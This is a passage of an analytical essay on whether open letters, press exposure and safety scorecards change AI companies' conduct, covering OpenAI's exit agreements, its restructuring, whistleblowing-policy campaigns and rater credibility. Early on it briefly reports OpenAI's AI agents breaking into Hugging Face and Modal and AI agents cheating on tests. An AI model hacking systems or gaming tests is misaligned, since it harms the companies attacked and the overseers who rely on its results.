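The companies' leaders were also changing their positions. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company's endorsement of a letter it helped write is weak evidence that its employees changed its mind. The employees may have influenced the company earlier, in private, but the published letter can't show that.

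OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a week before the employees wrote their letter. That incident probably encouraged people to sign, alarmed the executives and put pressure on the White House. If so, the later decisions would have followed the letter even if the letter had no effect. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), issued in September by the sponsors of three state laws, opens with reports of AI agents hacking companies and cheating on tests. But the incident didn't push everyone in the same direction. Hugging Face and Modal, the two companies that Axios names as victims of OpenAI's agents, both signed the open-weights letter.

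The effect of the open-weights letter is even harder to establish, because its main demand was that the US government not restrict open models. If no restrictions follow, the companies could claim to have prevented something that officials might never have done.

Some internal government documents would be much stronger evidence than any sequence of dates. One example is a memo in which an official changed position and gave the letter as the reason. Another is a pair of drafts of the same policy, one from before 28 July and one from after, if only the second dealt with pacing.

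### Why people sign, and whether letters change minds

In 2023 two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, contacted the first hundred signers of the pause letter to ask why they had signed. Their paper, *Why They're Worried*, found that relatively few of those who answered were mainly afraid that AI would soon threaten humanity's existence. Many were troubled by how fast companies were racing one another. Many also signed to draw attention to the subject, without expecting a six-month pause to happen.

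Someone who signed the letter to start a debate could be satisfied with what followed, even though the stated demand failed completely. But the sample is small and covers only people who signed early and chose to answer, so we can't infer from it what the other 30,000 wanted. People who talk to researchers after no pause has happened also have a reason to say they never expected one.

In polls, many Americans supported a pause. In April 2023 Jamie Elsey and David Moss of the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 adults and estimated that 51% of the public would support a pause on some AI research and 25% would oppose it. YouGov had found 58 to 61% support, and Elsey and Moss suggest that their own more neutral wording may explain the difference. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a poll of 2,000 Americans alongside its superintelligence statement. About 64% thought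 either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe or that nobody should ever develop it.

None of these polls measures a letter's effect on opinion, since none compares people who knew about the letter with similar people who did not. Trends over time don't isolate that effect either. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The pause letter came out between those surveys, but many people also tried ChatGPT for the first time in those months.

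The most relevant experiments tested headlines instead of letters. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments in which 10,800 participants read randomly assigned headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. This offers some reassurance about the pause letter, which critics had argued would distract the public from those harms.

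However, the participants answered soon after reading, and legislators are unlikely to worry about a change of opinion that fades in a week. Researchers could test letters directly by showing a random half of a sample the text of *Pacing the Frontier* and questioning everyone again a month later. They could also vary the signers, since readers might trust a warning from a company's engineers more than one from its chief executive, who could gain from rules that hold back competitors.

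### Three features that might explain the results

Letters seem more likely to succeed if the recipient has the power to comply, if outsiders can check whether it has complied, and if the signers can penalize it.

| Letter | Can outsiders check? | Can signers impose a cost? | Can the addressee comply? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven (2018) | Mostly | Yes, by leaving | Yes | Google let the contract expire and published principles |
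| Pause (2023) | Hardly, since training is private | Few could | Each company could, but would risk falling behind | No pause |
| Right to Warn (2024) | Policies yes, retaliation less so | Some, by speaking out | Yes | One company published a policy; legislators acted later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Yes | Only with many more votes | Yes | No concession, though the next major model had a card |
| Superintelligence (2025) | Poorly | Voters could, in time | Only if governments cooperate | No ban |
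| Open weights (2026) | Yes, if restrictions are public | Yes, through lobbying and investment | Yes | Too early to judge |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) | Poorly, since "support" is vague | On their employers more than on the government | Partly, since other countries must join | The Accord, which covers a different problem |

The Gemini letter is the most useful comparison with Maven. Google could have met either set of demands on its own, and the parliamentarians' requests were much easier to meet. Yet Google conceded far more to its staff. This suggests that making a clear, easily met demand isn't enough when the signers have little they can take away from the company.

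*Pacing the Frontier* had signers with a lot of leverage over their employers, but it was addressed to the US government. If a few hundred researchers left Anthropic or OpenAI, the company would suffer badly, while the government might only worry that they would go to a foreign competitor. The signers did not threaten to leave. They could have asked their employers to start work on pacing tools, as the Google staff had asked Pichai to end a contract. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hinted at this when he commented on the letter that he would like companies to begin designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

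Seven letters are too few to separate the effects of the three features, especially since anyone filling in such a table already knows most of the outcomes. A fairer test would be to have several people rate many more letters on the three features without seeing the outcomes, then check whether the ratings predict success.

### Setting the agenda or replacing action

Defenders of open letters often say that the letters work by changing what people in power discuss. This is plausible, and the European parliamentarians' reply and the Institute for Progress report are direct evidence that letters can do it. But the claim is also convenient for defenders, because almost any letter that gets press coverage can meet that standard. To count as more than publicity, agenda-setting should eventually lead to decisions that can be traced to the letter. Right to Warn comes closest, since members of Congress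 cited it and laws on the same subject followed, but the scandal over OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements could have produced the same laws.

The opposing criticism is that signing makes people feel they have done their part. Experiments on smaller causes have had mixed results. *The Nature of Slacktivism* (Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza, 2014) found that people who made a token gesture of support in public were less willing to give real help afterwards than people who made one in private. *Does Slacktivism Hurt Activism?* (Yu-Hao Lee and Gary Hsieh, 2013) found that people who signed an online petition were more likely to donate to a related charity. Neither experiment involved executives or engineers who could act on the problem through their jobs.

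The record is mixed among signers who could act on what they signed. Musk signed a call for a pause and then built a competitor to the companies it addressed. Several of the Right to Warn signers had already left OpenAI, and signing the letter added to that sacrifice. Amodei signed in July and promised outside evaluators access in September, so he doesn't seem to have used his signature as an excuse to do nothing more. But he made the slowdown itself depend partly on his rivals and on a government waiver, and a letter saying that nobody can slow down alone gives every company a respectable reason to keep going.

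Campaigners could make that excuse harder to use by asking signers for something they can do themselves. Amodei and the chief scientists who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could publish a design for the tools they want without the US government's permission. A tracker could record which of their companies have done so by July 2027.

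## Cases in which a company changed course after exposure

A company that reverses a policy within days of bad publicity may not be responding to it. The company may have already been planning the change, or an official may have demanded it in private. To judge what caused the outcome in a single case, researchers can use process tracing, in which they reconstruct how the decision came about and ask which explanation best fits the evidence.

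### How process tracing works

If a company has changed course after an exposure, researchers would check four things:

- Timing. If the company acted before the exposure, the exposure can't be the cause, unless the company knew it was coming.
- The company's stated reason. An explanation that embarrasses the company is usually more believable than one that flatters it.
- Internal documents. Emails and drafts show what managers were worried about before they had to explain themselves in public.
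- Rival explanations. A new law, a lawsuit or a competitor's announcement could have produced the same change, and each would have left its own traces.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished "hoop tests", which an explanation must pass to survive, from "smoking guns", which nearly prove it. The claim that exposure made a company change course passes a hoop test if the exposure came first, but this proves little because many other events also came before the change. A smoking gun would be an email in which a manager proposes the change because of a newspaper story. Failing to find such an email is much weaker evidence against the claim, because outsiders see few of a company's emails.

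### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff largely in equity, which they earn over several years. On 17 May 2024, Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI could lose their vested equity unless they promised never to criticise the company. They also couldn't acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to a passage from the story quoted by Willison (2024). *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk.

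Sam Altman apologised the next day. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and that he hadn't known about the provision. He did not announce a general release from the agreements people had already signed.

On Wednesday 22 May, Vox published the documents themselves. A letter signed by Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep their equity. In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days. When one former employee refused to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and warned instead that he would be excluded from future share sales. Altman had signed the 2023 incorporation papers that gave the company these powers.

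That same day Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, answered questions about the agreements at a weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). By evening OpenAI had told Vox that it would remove the non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from the ones they had signed. It wrote to former staff on Thursday, six days after the first story. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered most of them. It excluded anyone whose agreement was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

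OpenAI still controlled who could sell shares, which made its promise about vested equity less valuable. In at least two earlier sales, former employees could each sell only $2 million of shares, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. CNBC reported on these restrictions in June, and OpenAI changed them within weeks. According to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), the company gave everyone the same limit, stopped excluding people who had joined competitors, and said it would not use its power to force share buybacks. It kept the right to prioritize current staff when there were too few buyers, and it did not address the special rounds in which current staff could donate shares to charity for a tax benefit.

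The new rules seem to have lasted. When OpenAI held another share sale that December, Fortune (2024) reported that even the founders of its rival Anthropic might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they owned.

### Why exposure is the best explanation

The strongest evidence that exposure changed OpenAI's course is how closely its concessions followed the reporting. Altman made a promise about vested equity after a story about it, OpenAI released people from the agreements after Vox published them, and it changed its rules for share sales after CNBC reported on them. If the company had decided for its own reasons to treat former staff better, it would probably have fixed all of this at once.

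Kwon told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before the story. If this is true, OpenAI may already have been preparing to remove the provision before the story appeared.

A quick response is weaker evidence that exposure caused the change if the team was already close to finishing. As a rough calculation, suppose the team would have finished the job anyway at some point in the next 26 weeks, with every week equally likely. The chance of its finishing in the week after the story would then be 1 in 26, or about 4%. If exposure was the cause, the chance of a response within a week was higher, say 80%. That makes the quick response about 21 times as likely if exposure was the cause, so somebody who began undecided should be about 95% sure that it was. But if the team would have finished within four weeks anyway, the ratio drops to 3.2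 (80% ÷ 25%) and the confidence to 76%.

OpenAI's emails give some reason to doubt that it was nearly done. That spring, a company representative was still telling a departing employee that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". But the email may have been written before Kwon's team noticed the problem, so it isn't conclusive.

The timing also suggests that pressure from staff mattered most. Legislators can't have caused the May concessions, because Warren, Trahan and other members of Congress wrote to OpenAI only that summer. Staff had already reacted strongly. Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside the company, and anyone who held equity could expect the same treatment on leaving. Losing them would have been expensive for OpenAI. Giving up a threat that it said it had never carried out cost it no money, though it lost a way of keeping former staff quiet.

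The exposure did not fix everything. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could penalise staff who took concerns to federal regulators and made them give up their right to whistleblower rewards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop staff from going to regulators. That month, five senators also asked OpenAI to promise never to exclude critics from share sales, but it did not do so. CNBC's account of the June changes mentions no such promise.

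### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled its business, and many investors disliked this after the board briefly fired Altman in November 2023. In 2024 the company began planning to end that control and turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a public purpose against shareholders' interests.

On 9 April 2025, a coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits and community groups objected to the plan in a letter. Two days later, twelve former employees filed a brief opposing it in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They may have been able to sign the brief only because of the previous year's reversal, since people bound never to criticise OpenAI could hardly have done so. According to Fortune (2025), one of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices.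 Markov had since joined Anthropic, so OpenAI could point out that he worked for a competitor.

Later that month a group called Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate the plan and block it. The group listed six safeguards the plan threatened, including the caps on investors' returns and the rule that OpenAI's mission comes before profit.

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. Headlines presented the announcement as a major change, but the newsletter Obsolete soon argued that much less had changed than it seemed.

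Under the existing structure, the company's duty to its mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. The revised plan would let the nonprofit fire the new corporation's directors, but while in office the directors would have to weigh shareholders' interests too. Legal scholars found no case in which a Delaware court had held such a corporation liable for neglecting its mission. Not For Private Gain concluded that five of its six safeguards were still at risk and that the sixth, the profit caps, would disappear. SoftBank, which was investing $30 billion, seemed unworried, and its finance chief said that "nothing has really changed".

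### What the attorneys general got

The two attorneys general kept negotiating until October. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's Rob Bonta on 27 October 2025 and completed the restructuring the next day. Delaware set similar conditions. The main ones were:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation and can appoint and remove its directors.
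- On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can stop the release of a model.

OpenAI also accepted the requirements on committee staffing and board membership that critics later graded in the *OpenAI Report Card*. The agreement gave campaigners part of what they had wanted. Not For Private Gain had suggested a legal guarantee that the mission would come before profit. The attorneys general got that guarantee only for safety and security, and investors' profits were no longer capped.

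The officials' legal power probably explains most of these conditions. Attorneys general supervise charities, and these two could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. Even a delay would have hurt OpenAI, because SoftBank could take back $10 billion of its investment if the restructuring did not go ahead. The campaigners had no such power, and OpenAI could easily have ignored a letter sent only to it.

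The letters' added effect is harder to determine. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had told a court in December 2024 that she was reviewing the plan, so her office didn't need campaigners to alert it. Musk's lawsuit also added pressure.

The best evidence that the campaigns mattered is a 13-page defence of the revised plan, obtained by Obsolete, that OpenAI's lawyers sent to Bonta on 15 May 2025. In it they disputed the California coalition's letter of 9 April, including its claim that the nonprofit would lose control. They probably wouldn't have done so if they thought Bonta was ignoring the coalition. But they also named Musk nearly twenty times, so they may have been more worried about him.

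The lawyers' letter also said that the nonprofit would be able to fire the corporation's directors, which Not For Private Gain had recommended at about the same time. This could be a concession to the group or a detail that OpenAI had already settled but hadn't announced.

Dated drafts of the conditions set by the attorneys general would show whether the rule about safety and security appeared only after the April letters. If the rule was in the drafts before then, the campaigners may only have helped the officials keep it.

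### Asking companies to publish their whistleblowing policies

Companies usually have a policy on how staff can report wrongdoing and what protection they get. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit hosted by a German group that supports whistleblowers, launched a campaign to get AI companies to publish theirs. More than 35 organisations and academics joined. AIWI asks for two levels of openness in the campaign's open call, *AI Companies*. At Level 1, a company publishes its full policy. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how well the policy works, such as the number of reports it receives and how many of the people who made them later left.

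AIWI targeted six companies. The table shows where they stood when the campaign began and in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence for its latest AI Safety Index.

| Company | July 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public since October 2024 | Public, in a longer version |
| Anthropic | Not public | Partly public |
| Google DeepMind | Not public | Not public, though Google's code of conduct describes some reporting channels |
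| Meta | Not public | Not public; Meta says it is writing rules for AI risks |
| xAI | Not public | Not public |
| Mistral | Not public | Not public, though Mistral says it has a policy |

After the scandal over its exit agreements, OpenAI stopped threatening the equity of people who might criticise it. Five months later, it published a policy telling staff that they had a responsibility to speak up about suspected misconduct (OpenAI, 2024). Of the five companies that had published no policy when the campaign began, only Anthropic has since published one.

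Anthropic's whistleblowing policy, published in December 2025, covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can report anonymously, and reports go to the executive in charge of the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. Anthropic also promised to monitor whether the system works. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) says that Anthropic was the first to publish "without regulatory or scandal-driven pressure".

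The claim about scandal seems fair, but there was some regulatory pressure. SB 53 took effect about two weeks later and requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for serious safety concerns. METR notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers whistleblower protection, and that its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have been expected to comply since August 2025. The code lists publishing the whistleblower policy on a company's website as an example of good practice.

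Neither law nor campaigning alone explains why the companies responded differently, since the same rules applied to several of them and AIWI asked all of them for the same thing. The most likely explanation is that the rules gave Anthropic a reason to write or revise its policy, and that the campaign and the Future of Life Institute, which had made the same request, encouraged it to publish. Anthropic had also endorsed SB 53, so keeping its own policy secret would have looked inconsistent.

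In January 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page Raising Concerns Policy with a thirteen-page one. OpenAI promised to acknowledge reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days. In cases of retaliation, discrimination or harassment, it would also check in with the person who made the report 30 to 45 days after closing the case. AIWI had earlier sent OpenAI a review of the old policy. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the new policy at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations.

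OpenAI said that it was already revising the policy when AIWI's review arrived, so the review may not have caused the change. AIWI reported this itself, and the report is fairly believable because it weakens AIWI's own claim to credit. The new policy links to California's whistleblower page, which suggests that OpenAI had SB 53 in mind. OpenAI published the policy less than a month after AIWI reported on Anthropic's, and it would have been hard to write thirteen pages with separate provisions for several countries in that time. This makes it less likely that OpenAI wrote the policy to outdo Anthropic, as The Information's coverage suggested. OpenAI (2026) said that it has the policy because rigorous debate helps to make AI safe, which doesn't show which of these causes led to the update.

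OpenAI's draft from before the review would show whether the company had already included the follow-up checks. AIWI could make this test possible in future by asking a company for its current draft before sending any recommendations.

### Refusals, and what publication is worth

The companies that didn't publish their policies gave little explanation. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked xAI why its policy was private, the company answered that it applied only to xAI employees. OpenAI's policy is also meant for its own personnel, but anyone can read it. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not respond when the news site Transformer asked whether they would publish, for its article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* One company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

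A company that keeps its whistleblowing policy private may still have a good one. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute scored the quality of companies' policies out of 10, using survey answers as well as public documents. Google got 5.6, almost the same as Anthropic (5.7) and OpenAI (5.4). No company got any points for measuring how well its system works, so none is close to reaching Level 2.

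Publishing a policy does not make it safe to use. AIWI praised OpenAI's new version but still advised staff with serious concerns to talk to an independent lawyer before reporting them internally, because it could not tell whether OpenAI's promises against retaliation were legally enforceable beyond what the law already required. The campaign has so far changed what companies disclose and perhaps some of their rules, but outsiders cannot yet tell whether it has changed how companies treat people who complain.

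### What the successes share

OpenAI's exit agreements were a nearly ideal target for a public campaign. Signed documents made the practice hard to deny, and former staff could ask for something specific, to be released from the agreement. OpenAI could easily grant that request, and its current staff had the power to harm the company if it refused.

The campaign over the restructuring had fewer advantages. Its original demand, that the nonprofit stay in control, was clear but expensive to meet. OpenAI told Bonta that its unusual structure had kept many investors away. The documents were mostly legal papers that few people would read. Campaigners still got part of what they wanted because the officials they appealed to could block the deal.

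The whistleblowing campaign made a specific demand, and its remedy was perhaps the easiest of the three to carry out. But it had no leaked documents, and the people it reached could do little to a company that refused. Only one of the five companies that could have met its main demand did so, and only in part.

These cases suggest that whether a company changes course depends more on the audience's power than on how easy the remedy is. Google's different responses to its own staff and to the British parliamentarians fit this pattern.

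Documentary proof may matter mainly because it prevents a company's leaders from claiming ignorance. Until Vox published documents he had signed, Sam Altman could say he hadn't known about OpenAI's equity provision. Companies sometimes let outsiders document their conduct, and OpenAI widened its monitoring of internal AI agents after METR published such a review in October 2026.

### The campaigns that leave no record

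People usually study cases like these because something changed. Failed campaigns get less attention, which can make every tactic look more effective than it is. If journalists published leaked documents about 50 companies and 10 changed course, the true success rate would be 20%. But if researchers wrote about 9 of those successes and only 4 of the 40 failures, a reader would find 9 successes in 13 cases, a rate of 69%.

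Campaigners also have reasons to keep failures quiet. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, would not tell Transformer which company had sent the cease-and-desist letter, because he was still trying to work with it in private. That may well be the best way to change the company's mind, but anyone counting refusals will miss this one. Koch is also one of the writers who credited media coverage with making OpenAI back down in 2024. They are probably right, though campaigners tend to remember successful campaigns.

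Exposure alone was evidently not enough to change Meta's course in the case of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook. She published a book criticizing the company in 2025, and Meta used a clause in her contract to stop her from promoting it. The book and the attempt to silence her both got a lot of publicity, but the restriction was still in force that December. OpenAI's agreements had threatened the savings of almost everyone who worked there, while Meta was enforcing a contract against one former executive, so its current staff had less reason to see her problem as theirs.

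A better approach would be to list campaigns when they start, before anyone knows how they will end. For each one, researchers could record the demand, the evidence, the audience and a date for checking the result. They could then compare campaigns that had leaked documents with those that didn't, and count the failures in both groups.

A dispute at Google DeepMind would be a good early entry. In November 2026, Wilkins reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that employees in London were increasingly frustrated by legally binding limits on what they can say. The restrictions may continue after they leave, according to *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web. The complaint resembles the one at OpenAI in 2024, and Google's AI researchers have plenty of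 bargaining power. If the restrictions are still in place in November 2027, researchers should record that as carefully as they would a reversal.

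## How credibility is won, lost and attacked

A campaign can describe a company's conduct accurately and still achieve nothing if its audience doesn't believe it. In the compliance model, *b* is the chance that people who notice a record also believe it. Researchers don't appear to have measured *b* for any AI watchdog, but they have run experiments on the credibility of scientists and journals, which also depend on a reputation for accuracy.

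### What advocacy costs

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how this affected trust in the journal. In the summer of 2021, 4,260 American adults took part in an online experiment. Half, chosen at random, read a summary of the endorsement, including its criticism of Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. The other half read about *Nature*'s new visual design. Zhang analysed the answers of the 3,885 people who preferred either Biden or Trump.

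The table gives the effects of reading about the endorsement in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers varied. A fall of 0.85 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the sample to roughly the bottom fifth.

| Belief | Effect on Trump supporters | Effect on Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (not significant) |
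| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (not significant) |

In an audience split evenly between the two camps, trust in *Nature*'s knowledge would fall by about 0.37 on average. The journal got little in return, because people's opinions of the two candidates hardly changed.

The endorsement also affected what people chose to read. Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants. Among Trump supporters who had read about the redesign, 37.1% asked for *Nature*'s articles. Reading about the endorsement instead lowered that share by 14.2 percentage points, or 38%.

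Suppose belief in an AI watchdog fell by the same proportion among one party's legislators. In the earlier example, *b* would drop from 0.6 to 0.37 and the company's expected loss would drop from $6 million to $3.7 million. Complying would cost $5 million, so a company that had been keeping its promise would now break it.

Zhang questioned people immediately after they read the message, so the distrust may have faded soon afterwards. The experiment also doesn't show whether organisations other than journals would lose trust in the same way.

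Supporting a policy seems much safer than supporting a candidate. In an experiment published in 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested reactions to a fictional scientist, Dr Dave Wilson. IFLScience's *Scientists shouldn't be too scared of the public when discussing climate change* gives the sample as 1,235 people. Each read a short biography of Wilson and one of six Facebook posts by him, which ranged from reporting a recent finding to calling for limits on emissions from coal plants.

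Wilson lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants, as one of the researchers explained in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* (The Conversation). The loss was small, according to *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* (Eos), and people may have been objecting to nuclear power rather than to advocacy.

Only about 206 people read each post, so the researchers could easily have missed an effect smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. The effects Zhang found on trust in scientists generally were smaller than that. None of Wilson's posts was partisan, and Eos noted that people might react differently to advocacy by an institution. In a commentary quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner warned against treating the results as a "green light" to say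 anything without considering the repercussions.

Zhang reconciles the two experiments using Donner's idea that advocacy is a matter of degree. Telling people how to vote is strong advocacy, and supporting a specific policy is weaker. By this reasoning, a watchdog that lists a company's broken promises and supports a bill like SB 53 risks much less credibility than one that endorses a candidate.

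Surprise made the damage worse. Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust in *Nature* as those who were sure the journal had made one. An academic group known for neutrality may therefore lose more trust by suddenly campaigning than an openly campaigning group like the Future of Life Institute would, although sceptics may trust the campaigning group less to begin with.

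### How far ratings of the same company disagree

Even readers who trust a rater's motives may doubt its measurements. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared how six agencies that serve investors rated the same 924 companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99.

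AI safety ratings are harder to agree on than credit ratings because safety is a less definite thing to measure and developers have no well-established standards for reporting on it. Credit ratings measure the chance that a borrower will default, and companies report their finances under such standards.

Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and traced the disagreement to three causes:

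- Measurement (56%). Agencies assessed the same thing differently. One might judge a company's treatment of its workers by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases.
- Scope (38%). Some agencies covered subjects, such as lobbying, that others left out.
- Weight (6%). Agencies disagreed about how much each subject should count.

AI scorecards disagree for similar reasons. Anthropic came first in the AI Safety Index but in the middle of Stanford's transparency index, largely because the two cover different subjects. METR and the Midas Project both covered the Seoul commitments and still gave very different impressions of how many companies had complied. If AI scorecards resemble ESG ratings, agreeing on weights would resolve very little, and graders would first have to agree on what counts as evidence.

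Even members of one team can disagree this much. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the six ESG agencies scored 0.55. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. In the study of the White House commitments, where pairs of researchers initially agreed on 75.6% of decisions and chance alone would have produced about half, a roughly comparable figure is

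(0.756 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.51.

Those researchers discussed every disagreement before finalizing the scores, which should have made the results more reliable. A scorecard by a single author lacks that safeguard. When Zach Stein-Perlman launched a new version of AI Lab Watch in 2025, he admitted that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. In the comments on Stein-Perlman (2025), *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one reader asked what a score of 37% would mean. Stein-Perlman told another reader that the numbers were much better than nothing.

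Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect. If an agency gave a company a high score in one category, it tended to score that company highly in the others. A reviewer for the AI Safety Index who admires Anthropic's research could be too generous about its whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute could calculate the size of this effect and publish the result without revealing anyone's grades.

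Disagreement between raters weakens the pressure on companies, which get conflicting signals about what to improve and can advertise whichever rating is most favourable. But forcing all raters to use one standard might be worse. In a follow-up on ESG ratings, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found useful information in the scores despite the disagreement. They opposed standardisation because it would make an imperfect measure permanent and companies could learn to manipulate it.

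### False names on the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute at first let people sign its March 2023 pause letter without checking who they were. The list soon included false signatures for China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun said publicly that he hadn't signed and disagreed with the letter's premise. The institute removed false signatures and held back new signatures while it checked them.

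Even a small share of false signatures could have damaged the letter, because readers don't give every name equal weight. Thirty would have been only 0.1% of its 30,000 signatures, but the letter got attention because of a few dozen famous signers, so one false famous name could do more harm than hundreds of false unknown ones. Separately, Timnit Gebru and her co-authors, whose paper the letter cited, publicly objected to how the letter described the dangers of AI.

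The mistakes don't seem to have ruined the letter's reputation with legislators, since twelve members of the European Parliament published a sympathetic reply within weeks. Organisers can easily avoid such mistakes by confirming each signature before displaying it, for instance through a work email address. These checks are even more important when signers are anonymous, as some were for *Pacing the Frontier*, because outsiders can't spot a false signature.

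### The AI Safety Index's own interests

The Future of Life Institute has stronger opinions than most graders, and two of the ten information-sharing indicators in its AI Safety Index concern its own projects. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, which the institute organised. A company could have good safety practices and still oppose the ban that the statement proposed.

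If reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, these two would be worth at most 0.14 points of a company's overall score. That is too little to explain Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI, and both companies answered the survey. But Z.ai answered it, Alibaba Cloud did not, and Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead, so the credit for answering, worth up to 0.07 points, could have decided their order.

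Some reviewers are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which lobbies for AI regulation, and David Krueger founded Evitable, which campaigns about AI's risks. The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". This may be true if it means they have no financial ties to the companies. But OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode and the institute less than a year before the July 2026 edition, and Encode had filed a brief against OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI could reasonably question whether Encode's president should grade it.

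One reviewer has little influence on the average but can still change a company's grade. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. If one of the seven reviewers had graded it a third of a letter higher in every domain, its score would have risen by about 0.04, enough for a C+. This isn't evidence of bias. The panel still ranked OpenAI second of nine, and the institute said the company led the industry in risk assessment.

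The AI Whistleblower Initiative helped with the Index's research on whistleblowing policies while campaigning for companies to publish theirs. It knows the subject well but also has a position on what the companies should do.

The institute has several safeguards. Outside experts do the grading against absolute standards and can write justifications. The institute uses the same search procedures for every company, prefers original documents to reports about them, and publishes the evidence along with companies' full survey answers. It says the survey fills gaps in public information, and it acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments".

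In its 2026 survey, the institute asks companies whether each of their outside testers has financial or governance ties to them. It could ask its own reviewers the same question and publish the answers, along with any lawsuits or campaigns involving a graded company. It could also excuse reviewers from grading a company they are in a legal dispute with.

The July 2026 edition also contains some careless mistakes. The summary table gives OpenAI a C, but the text on the overall rankings gives it a C+. Both put its score at 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3, so the table is right. Elsewhere, the institute says it graded nine companies but introduces a list of all nine as "the eight companies". Neither mistake changes a score, but a company that wants to discredit the grading could easily quote them.

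### OpenAI's subpoenas

On 19 August 2025, a man came to the home of Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder and only employee, to serve legal papers. Johnston was away, and OpenAI eventually emailed two subpoenas for documents, one to him and one to the group. At least seven nonprofits received such subpoenas, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025).

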